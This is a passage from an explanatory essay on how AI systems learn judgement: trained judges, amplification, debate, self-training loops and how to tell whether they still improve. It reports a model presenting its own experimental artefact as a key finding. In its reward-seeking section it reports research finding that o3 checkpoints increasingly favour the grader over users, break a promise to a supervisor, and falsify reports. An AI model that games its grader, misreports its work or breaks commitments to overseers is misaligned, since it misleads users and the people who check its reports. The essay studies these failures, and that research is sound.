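This doesn't require a very accurate judge. If usefulness and scores both followed bell curves, a correlation of about 0.4 would be enough to keep 82% of the most useful 5% of proposals. Such a judge would be poor at picking the single best proposal, but it could still recognise many that aren't worth running. Filtering can therefore start to help at this level of accuracy, as long as the developer uses the judge only to remove the weakest proposals.

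Xu and colleagues also asked the models that had written the proposals to judge them by scoring each one, comparing pairs, ranking short lists or naming the worst in a group. All four methods lost more of the top proposals than the judge trained to separate the best from the rest. Showing a model four similar proposals with their results made no significant difference. A version of the Qwen model trained to predict each proposal's rank did better than many of the prompted judges but still lost more top proposals than the judge trained to pick out the best. Both trained judges had learned from real results, so what a judge learns to predict matters as well as the data.

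The new proposals came from the same five models and concerned the same 12 tasks as the training data. The judge may have learned general signs of a promising method, or facts about these tasks, such as which kinds of program run out of time. Testing it on tasks missing from the training data could help tell which it learned. Until someone runs that test, the result supports training a judge for a task that people will work on for a long time, but not using that judge on a new task.

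The number of tests needed to build the training data matters for the same reason. The data contained an average of about 3,400 tested proposals per task. Xu and colleagues also added their method to an existing system for automated research, which generates 1,600 proposals in a full search. On all five tasks they tried, the combined system found a better program than the original and passed the original's final score after fewer tests. The score rose from 0.906 to 0.918 for ranking genes and from 0.629 to 0.679 for detecting anomalies. But training the judge took thousands of tests, so it reduces the total only if the judge will screen many more proposals.

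Separate trials on two of the tasks suggest that the method's two parts have different effects. On the gene task, withholding information mainly raised the final score, while the trained judge mainly made the search faster. Combining them gave the best result on both tasks.

### More search with the wrong judge

*Recipes for Creativity* (Anderson, Verhoef and Zohrehvand, 2026) describes a similar search run without first training a judge. It adapted FunSearch, a method designed for mathematical problems, to invent recipes for the 2024 Pillsbury Bake-Off, an American cooking contest. A language model wrote recipes with accompanying short stories. A second model scored them on criteria like the contest's, and the best ones became examples for the next round. One recipe that survived 30 rounds tops crescent rolls with yuzu-flavoured tomatoes, prosciutto and a cream of matcha and parmesan.

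Repeated search raised the score inside the loop from 4.00 to 4.71 out of 5. Four language models then rated the winning recipes for creativity, and this score stayed at about 4.1. Adding rounds didn't help either, as recipes from searches of 5, 15 and 30 rounds averaged 3.92, 3.84 and 3.93. In terms of the best-of-n formula, the search had selected strongly for a score that was almost unrelated to the final creativity rating.

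The two scores measured different things. The contest's criteria covered the story as well as the recipe, while the final judges rated qualities such as originality and the amount of detail. Some of the rise in scores inside the loop may have come from better stories, which the final judges did not rate. The search favoured recipes that scored well on the contest's criteria, but nobody had checked beforehand that this would make them more creative.

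The final ratings were lower when a model with 17 billion parameters chose the recipes than when a model with 8 billion did. The larger model was also one of the four final raters, so we would expect any favouritism to help the recipes it had chosen. Anderson and colleagues suggest that larger judges may be less suited to the kind of novelty that earns high final ratings. The size of the judge and the randomness of the generator together explained only a small part of the differences between recipes, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

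The generated recipes scored higher on average than 30 real entries, which scored 3.64. But language models did all the rating, and they ranked the real contest's winner near the top, not first. Rating a recipe is also very different from judging the dish. The experiment is good evidence that more search doesn't fix a mismatch between two measures, but it doesn't show much about whether anyone would enjoy the food.

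### Judgement in research work

Current models can produce most parts of a research project, which makes weak judgement easier to see. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own work, such as planning projects and designing charts, and marked the results by the standard it applies to its staff. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, October 2026). They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement.

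GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The experiment was within its abilities, and it could presumably have spotted the fault if someone had pointed to it, but it did not suspect that a striking result might be an artefact.

Good examples weren't enough to teach judgement. Even after being shown many graphics in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered one, while a staff designer drew a simple chart. However, Epoch AI removed one basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually completes it acceptably on the first attempt.

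Newer models also fell short. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the staff standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities.

However, these tasks and standards come from a single organisation, and some of the failures, such as the cluttered chart, may partly reflect its house style. Several organisations would need to judge the work, without knowing who did it, to separate the effect of house style from a general lack of judgement.

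### Learning taste from human responses

A poem can't be run and scored like a program, so a judge of poetry has to learn from people's preferences, as reward models already do. Gwern argues in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* that this teaches a model what is popular rather than what any particular person likes. He cites research in which people disagreed about simple summaries up to 35% of the time, and criticizes researchers for treating such disagreement as noise.

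A judge trained on average ratings can pick a poem that is nobody's favourite. Suppose half of a magazine's readers give a spare poem 9 out of 10 and an ornate one 2, the other half do the reverse, and everyone gives a bland third poem 6. The first two poems average 5.5, so the judge will pick the bland one. Averaging removes differences in taste along with random error. A judge trained on one reader's ratings would preserve that reader's taste, but it would need many more ratings from that reader to separate taste from mood.

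Citations are a similar record of how scientists respond to research. A judge trained on them could learn which papers attract attention, but it would also learn to favour papers that are popular for reasons other than their quality.

Human responses can also stop being an outside check on a model. Gwern describes people who learned to write from ChatGPT and now produce its style unaided, and worries that models are beginning to shape the human preferences they learn from. If readers come to like the way models write, their approval will no longer independently test the model's taste. The evidence is mostly Gwern's own observation and concerns models from around 2024, but the risk applies to any judge that learns from an audience it has influenced.

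Gwern thinks developers could fix much of this if they cared to. The music company Suno retrained the model that wrote its dull lyrics, and the image generator Midjourney added controls that let users move away from its house style. These examples show changes to the output, but neither shows that a model learned to recognise good lyrics or pictures for itself.

Gwern's later essay, *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025), suggests that a mathematician's research taste may come down to a fairly small number of settings, such as how long to persist with a difficult problem (an illustration not taken from the essay). On this account, the mathematician works on problems under one group of settings and slowly adjusts them according to the results. If this is right, a learner may need relatively few outcomes, which would help because a research project can take years to succeed or fail. The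 idea is speculation from a draft and has no experiment behind it.

The essay also describes getting good writing from models by having them generate ideas, rank them and select the best. Gwern found that by 2025 it was possible to "curate good stuff" from the results. A person with developed taste did the curating, so this shows that the candidates had improved, but not that the model's ranking would have been good enough on its own.

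### Does taste come from making things?

All these methods train a judge on work and its results. An opposing view holds that taste grows mainly through making things and acting on the feedback. Someone who chooses a question, designs the experiment and sees it fail learns something about choosing questions that they wouldn't learn by only carrying out another person's plan. On this view, the judge doesn't need to be trained first. The feedback can be noisy and incomplete, as it is for most writers, because it only has to keep the maker's own sense of quality roughly accurate.

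A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein offers some support. One kitten walked around an enclosure, and its movements pulled a second kitten around in a small basket, so that both saw much the same things. Only the kitten that walked learned to guide its movements normally by sight. The basket kitten failed to put out its paws when someone lowered it towards a surface. Similarly, in Manu Kapur's classroom studies, students who struggled with a problem before instruction often understood the idea better than students who had the instruction first. Berg's laboratory "creators" also picked the most popular product more often after a short spell of inventing.

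But the kitten in the basket lacked a skill of movement, which is closer to generating than to judging. Other evidence shows that animals and models can learn to judge from others' work without producing any themselves. Female zebra finches don't sing, yet they choose between males partly by their songs, and females that grow up without hearing adult song lack the usual preference for well-learned songs. The Stanford judge never proposed a method, and ForeCritic, the judge trained on the results of real machine-learning runs, learned to compare programs without having to write them.

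Making things may still be the best way to get useful experience. It gives learners a steady supply of their own mistakes, which are the hardest for them to see and grow subtler as they improve. Reading only other people's published work would show them few mistakes and none of their own. DeepSeek's system learned from its own attempts, with the judge training on proofs the latest generator had written and the generator learning to assess its own proofs.

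Researchers could test whether making adds anything beyond this supply by copying the design of the kitten experiment. One group would draft poems and get readers' reactions, and each member of a second group would see one writer's drafts and the same reactions without writing anything. If both groups then judged new poems equally well, the writers would have learned from the feedback rather than from writing. Berg's experiment didn't separate the two, because the people who listed criteria had no inventions to look at.

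The answer may depend on whether the work is finished. A judge can learn from a record of results which finished programs tend to run well, whoever wrote them. But how good a rough idea becomes depends on who develops it, so other people's results are little help in predicting what a poet could do with a half-written line in a month. To judge that, the poet needs a record of their own earlier drafts, including those that looked weak at first but turned out well.

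## What follows for self-training and amplification schemes?

The judges in the previous section learned from experts' marks or from thousands of tested results, but some tasks offer neither. If a model writes a million lines of software, no expert can read all of it carefully, and the worst faults may take years to appear. *Amplification* tries to get better judgement from an existing model, usually by letting a person work with many copies of it.

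### Iterated distillation and amplification

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano developed the best-known scheme of this kind. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start from the problem that people usually train a model by demonstrating a task or judging the results. When a task is too complicated for anyone to judge, developers may fall back on a goal that is easier to specify, and the model may then learn the wrong thing. Their scheme builds up a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critical essay, sets it out as a recursion:

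1. **Start.** There is a person H and a simple model A₀.
2. **Amplify.** H works on a hard question with the help of many copies of A₀.
3. **Distil.** Developers train a new model, A₁, to do quickly and automatically what H and the copies did together.
4. **Repeat.** H works on harder questions with copies of A₁, and so on.

In symbols, Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ)).

Suppose the question is whether a long novel contradicts itself, and A₀ can reliably read only one chapter. H asks each copy to list the facts about the characters in one chapter, then asks other copies to compare the lists in pairs. One copy finds that a man who dies in chapter 2 gets married in chapter 19, a contradiction that no copy could have found by reading a single chapter. A₁ learns to answer the question about a whole novel directly. In the next round, H gives each copy of A₁ one novel from a series of ten and looks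 for contradictions across the series.

H only has to choose good questions and combine the answers, and never has to judge a whole novel. The hope is that a person can do this no matter how hard the original question is.

Christiano and colleagues say the method is closely related to *expert iteration*, in which a program searches ahead from a network's first guesses and the network learns to imitate the result of the search. AlphaZero learned chess this way. The rules of chess determine who won, so a network that learns from bad searches loses games. But the tasks that amplification is meant to reach have no such rules, so if H and the copies overlook a mistake, A₁ learns it.

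### Each round needs a new advantage

Let qₙ be the average quality of Aₙ's answers, aₙ the advantage of the amplified group over a single copy, and εₙ the quality lost in distillation. Then

qₙ₊₁ = qₙ + aₙ − εₙ.

A round helps only if aₙ is larger than εₙ. Suppose the first advantage is 10 points, each later one is 40% smaller than the one before, and distillation always loses 3 points. The first three rounds add 7, 3 and 0.6 points. The fourth loses about 0.8, because the group's advantage has fallen to about 2.2 points, less than the 3 lost in distillation.

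The advantage shrinks because distillation is designed to remove it. Once A₁ can check a whole novel, dividing the chapters among its copies adds little, and H has to move on to a series of novels. The scheme therefore needs a steady supply of questions that the group can answer and the current model can't.

Now suppose H asks a hundred copies to read the whole novel and picks the report that seems best. This is best-of-n selection with H as the judge, so H's accuracy limits what extra copies can add. A₁ learns to write the sort of report H likes, so H finds less to reject in the next hundred. Extra thinking time has the same limit if a model spends it on drafts it can't rank.

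Errors can accumulate when a task is divided among copies of a model. If an answer depends on twenty parts and each copy gets its part right 95% of the time, all twenty are right only 36% of the time. Giving each part to three copies and taking the majority answer raises this to 86% if their errors are independent. If all three make the same mistakes, it stays at 36%. Copies of one model share their training, so the real figure will be between these two, and a developer would have to measure it.

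Some questions may also be hard to split into parts. Someone who asks fourteen assistants to each assess one line of a sonnet still has to judge the sonnet as a whole.

### Can a model state the flaws it detects?

A copy that detects a problem in chapter 19 but can't explain it gives H only a verdict to trust or ignore. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with OpenAI models in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. One summary said that a story about a quiet, hard-working king was set in a medieval kingdom. A critique pointed out that the setting was a video game, since the king was Steve from *Minecraft*.

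People looking for faults in summaries found about 50% more when they could read the model's critiques. People had written some of the summaries to mislead, and readers with critiques found the intended flaw in these 50% more often. Finding more faults is useful, but it isn't the same as choosing the better of two summaries, since a critic could find fault with any summary.

Saunders and colleagues then compared a model's ability to write answers, to detect that an answer has a flaw, and to state the flaw. They trained each model on all the tasks together, so that any knowledge it used to detect flaws would also be available for stating them. As the models grew, their ability to state flaws showed no clear trend of catching up with their ability to detect them. Even the large models may therefore have had relevant knowledge that did not appear in their critiques. A developer could still use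 the yes-or-no verdicts to filter answers, but nobody could check the reasons behind them.

More encouragingly, larger models were generally better at criticising their own summaries, even though better summaries are harder to fault. Unlike the small models, they could also use their critiques to improve the summaries.

Critics can also report faults that don't exist. In 2024 an OpenAI team led by Nat McAleese trained a model to criticise computer code, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also invented some. Reviewers who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so they helped mainly by rejecting false alarms.

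In *debate*, two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. Christiano and Amodei explain in OpenAI's account of amplification that debate and amplification both use indirect supervision for tasks that people can neither perform nor judge directly. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For weaker models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

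The judges had a lot to gain, because they hadn't seen the story. A program also verified whether each debater's quotations appeared in it, which gave the judges a small exact check. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate worked better than having one model argue for an assigned answer. Compared with a judge answering alone, it clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. The results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the debaters and the judge had the same information.

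These experiments used older models, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. Critique and debate can give a judge missing information. It is much less certain whether they help a judge who has all the information but can't follow the argument, which is the situation amplification will face as its questions get harder.

### A dispute that began with evolution

Quintin Pope and Zvi Mowshowitz, two writers on AI, debated whether self-improvement can go far without an exact test. Their exchange grew out of an argument about the *sharp left turn*, a proposed moment when an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow its developers' methods for controlling its goals. People who expect such a turn often cite human evolution as a precedent.

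Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replied that the human case had a special cause. When an animal dies, what it learned is lost. Culture let humans pass some of this learning on, so their abilities grew far faster than their genes changed. AI developers already carry learning from one model to the next, so Pope expected no comparable jump.

The researcher Steven Byrnes objected that humans and AlphaZero can learn on their own in a way that language models could not. Pope answered that such learning depends mostly on a gap between generating and judging. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz agreed that this was important but argued that judging doesn't have to be easier than generating, as long as the judge can usefully tell outputs apart.

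The covariance formula for the generation–verification gap supports the correction, since nothing in it depends on how hard the answers were to produce.

Pope described the loop of generating, judging and training in the comments below the response. The judge might be another model, a person or a program that runs the output and scores it. Developers can repeat the loop for as long as the scores reflect real ability, and they may be able to build a better judge from each new model. Pope wrote that in most fields the scores eventually stop reflecting how good the outputs are, and repeating the loop no longer helps.

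Chess is an extreme exception, though a strategy can look strong because its opponent is weak. Developers therefore test each new version against many earlier ones. Pope counted mathematical proofs as another exception, but wrote that "the world would look extremely different" if there were a quick and reliable way to test which of two scientific theories or engineering designs was better.

Mowshowitz tentatively replied that the process produces a model that maximises the judge's score. Such a model inherits the judge's flaws and learns to exploit them, and later rounds would probably magnify those flaws. On this view, a scheme like Christiano's is safe only if the judge in every round can withstand a generator that is, in effect, searching for the judge's weaknesses. Mowshowitz expected this to be possible only in rare fields such as chess.

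The two accounts are more compatible than the tone of the exchange suggests. Pope describes when the benefit ends, and Mowshowitz describes what happens if a developer continues past that point. The earlier example of a judge that never notices certain mistakes shows both, since accuracy rose for two rounds of filtering and then fell. Random errors in judging alone would not cause that decline, so Mowshowitz's warning matters most when the judge consistently misjudges something the generator can learn to produce.

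### Mathematics and METR's tests

AI systems have since advanced far in mathematics, much as Pope's argument implies. By late 2026 they had solved famous problems that had been open for decades, and computers had checked some of the proofs step by step. Progress in other fields is less clear. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster improvement on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. It warns that tasks without such checks may not have seen the same acceleration.

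A proof checker also removes most of the problem that Mowshowitz described. Confident prose doesn't affect its verdict, and further training against it won't reveal a style of false proof that it accepts. The weak point is the formal statement of the theorem. If someone mistranslates a conjecture into the checker's language, the generator may prove something easier, and the checker will accept it. People still have to read the statement, though it is usually far shorter than the proof, and decide which theorems are worth proving.

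Work with no exact check is the harder test of Pope's view. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports on tests at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's mostly software-related tasks, the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached up to 27 hours. They were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

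One such task was to design a new test of AI abilities, which METR's researchers then assessed. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a year earlier METR had rated the models' designs "clearly below the bar". Newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", although METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

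These results count against the simple view that progress stops wherever there is no exact test. They don't refute Pope, who allowed a person to act as the judge and was describing a training loop rather than the abilities of finished models. The models may have got better at designing tests because they trained on more human writing, learned from people's ratings, or carried over skills from programming. METR's tests can't separate these causes. The philosophy result is more direct evidence about the loop, because scoring arguments is a form of judging. Until models score arguments as well as people do, a model that trains on arguments it has scored itself will be learning from a worse judge than a person.

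AI companies' own work provides similar evidence. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such data with time horizons estimated from benchmark scores, requiring the model to succeed 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of that difference may come from vague instructions or missing background, which make real tasks harder but aren't evidence about judgement. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-score tasks to remain difficult to establish.

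### Do models learn to serve the grader?

Mowshowitz predicted that a generator would exploit its judge. It might do so by accident, having learned a habit that happened to earn high scores. More worryingly, it might learn to work out what the judge rewards and do that, whatever it is. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*.

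Ordinary tests can't detect it reliably. While the grader rewards what the user wants, a model that serves the user and a model that serves the grader behave identically. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore created a conflict between them:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
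2. They trained one copy of a model on each set. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used a given style.

If one copy uses a style 90% of the time when the grader is supposed to like it, and the other uses it 10% of the time when users are supposed to like it, the gap is 80 points in the grader's favour. If the model served users, the gap would be in their favour.

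The documents had to set the two parties against each other because earlier trials with only one party had failed. In one of those trials, the documents reported that European law required a certain style. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted it, apparently reasoning that the leadership would want to obey the law. In most tests on models trained to please a known party, the improved method correctly identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to its weak training.

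They then applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that used reinforcement learning but no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, models from later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

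In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which a model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. The late model's 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents, which suggests that it already behaved as if finishing the task was what counted.

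The evidence has limits. On two of the four main coding tests, the rise over training was smaller and less certain. O3 is no longer a recent model, and these versions had not gone through the safety training that OpenAI's released models receive. Some unnoticed difference between the sets of documents could have influenced the results. But the results support a stronger form of Mowshowitz's warning. A generator that has only copied its judge's errors will repeat them, while one that tries to satisfy the judge may change its behaviour as soon as it learns of a new judge. More varied training may not help, because both kinds of generator get the same reward whenever the grader is right.

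### Telling the outcomes apart

A self-training or amplification scheme can stop improving because the judge no longer adds anything, continue towards the wrong target, or keep improving because of an outside check. A developer can't tell which of these is happening from the judge's own scores, since they may rise in all three cases.

The most useful measurement is the generation–verification gap for the current generator, which requires a set of problems kept out of training and an outside check on the answers. To measure the gap in each round, the developer samples several answers to every problem, has the judge select among them, and uses the outside check to compare the selected answers with a random sample of the rest.

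| Outcome | Scores from an unchanged judge | Quality by the outside check | Gain from the judge's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop stops | Level off | Levels off | Near zero |
| Wrong target | Keep rising | Flat or falling | Zero or negative |
| Continued improvement | Usually rise | Keeps rising on new problems | Stays positive while the judge or the problems are updated |

Scores from different rounds are comparable only if the same judge gives them. A developer who retrains the judge should keep a copy of the old one and use it to score the new answers as well.

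If the loop has stopped producing improvement, pass@k on the outside check helps find the reason. Suppose a model gets 45% of problems right on one attempt and 80% right at least once in a hundred attempts. The model still generates correct answers that the judge fails to select, so the developer needs a better judge. If the hundred-attempt figure is only 47%, even a perfect judge could raise accuracy by only two points, and the generator needs new problems or worked solutions.

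The developer of an amplification scheme can compare the group's answers with those of a single copy given the same amount of computation. The developer can also replace the person's choices among the copies' answers with random ones. If random choices work just as well, the extra copies are supplying candidates or dividing the labour, and nobody's judgement is improving the result.

Checking a self-training scheme requires more independently checked answers as the scheme matures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 40% to 64% at the usual significance level, a developer needs about 65 checked answers before the rise and 65 after. Detecting a later fall from 67% to 58% takes about 450 before and 450 after. A developer who keeps using the small set that was adequate for the first round could easily miss the decline.

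When no exact check exists, developers can plant known flaws, as Saunders and colleagues did with their misleading summaries, and count how many the judge finds. A judge that misses them is inadequate, but one that finds them all may be inadequate too, because planted flaws may be easier to notice than those a strong generator produces. Højmark and colleagues' method tests whose preferences a model follows, which doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. If the model increasingly favours the grader's preferences from one round to the next, the scheme may be training it towards the wrong goal, even while the outside check still shows progress. This warning is useful because a reward-seeking model that recognises the outside check may try to satisfy it as it would any other grader.

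The outside check also loses its independence if developers use it to choose between models. Suppose they train twenty equally good versions and test each on 450 answers. By luck alone, the highest score will be about four points above that version's true accuracy. If they then train that version further and repeat the process, they are selecting for whatever scores well on the check. A separate set of problems, used only once, would give them an unbiased estimate of the chosen version's accuracy.
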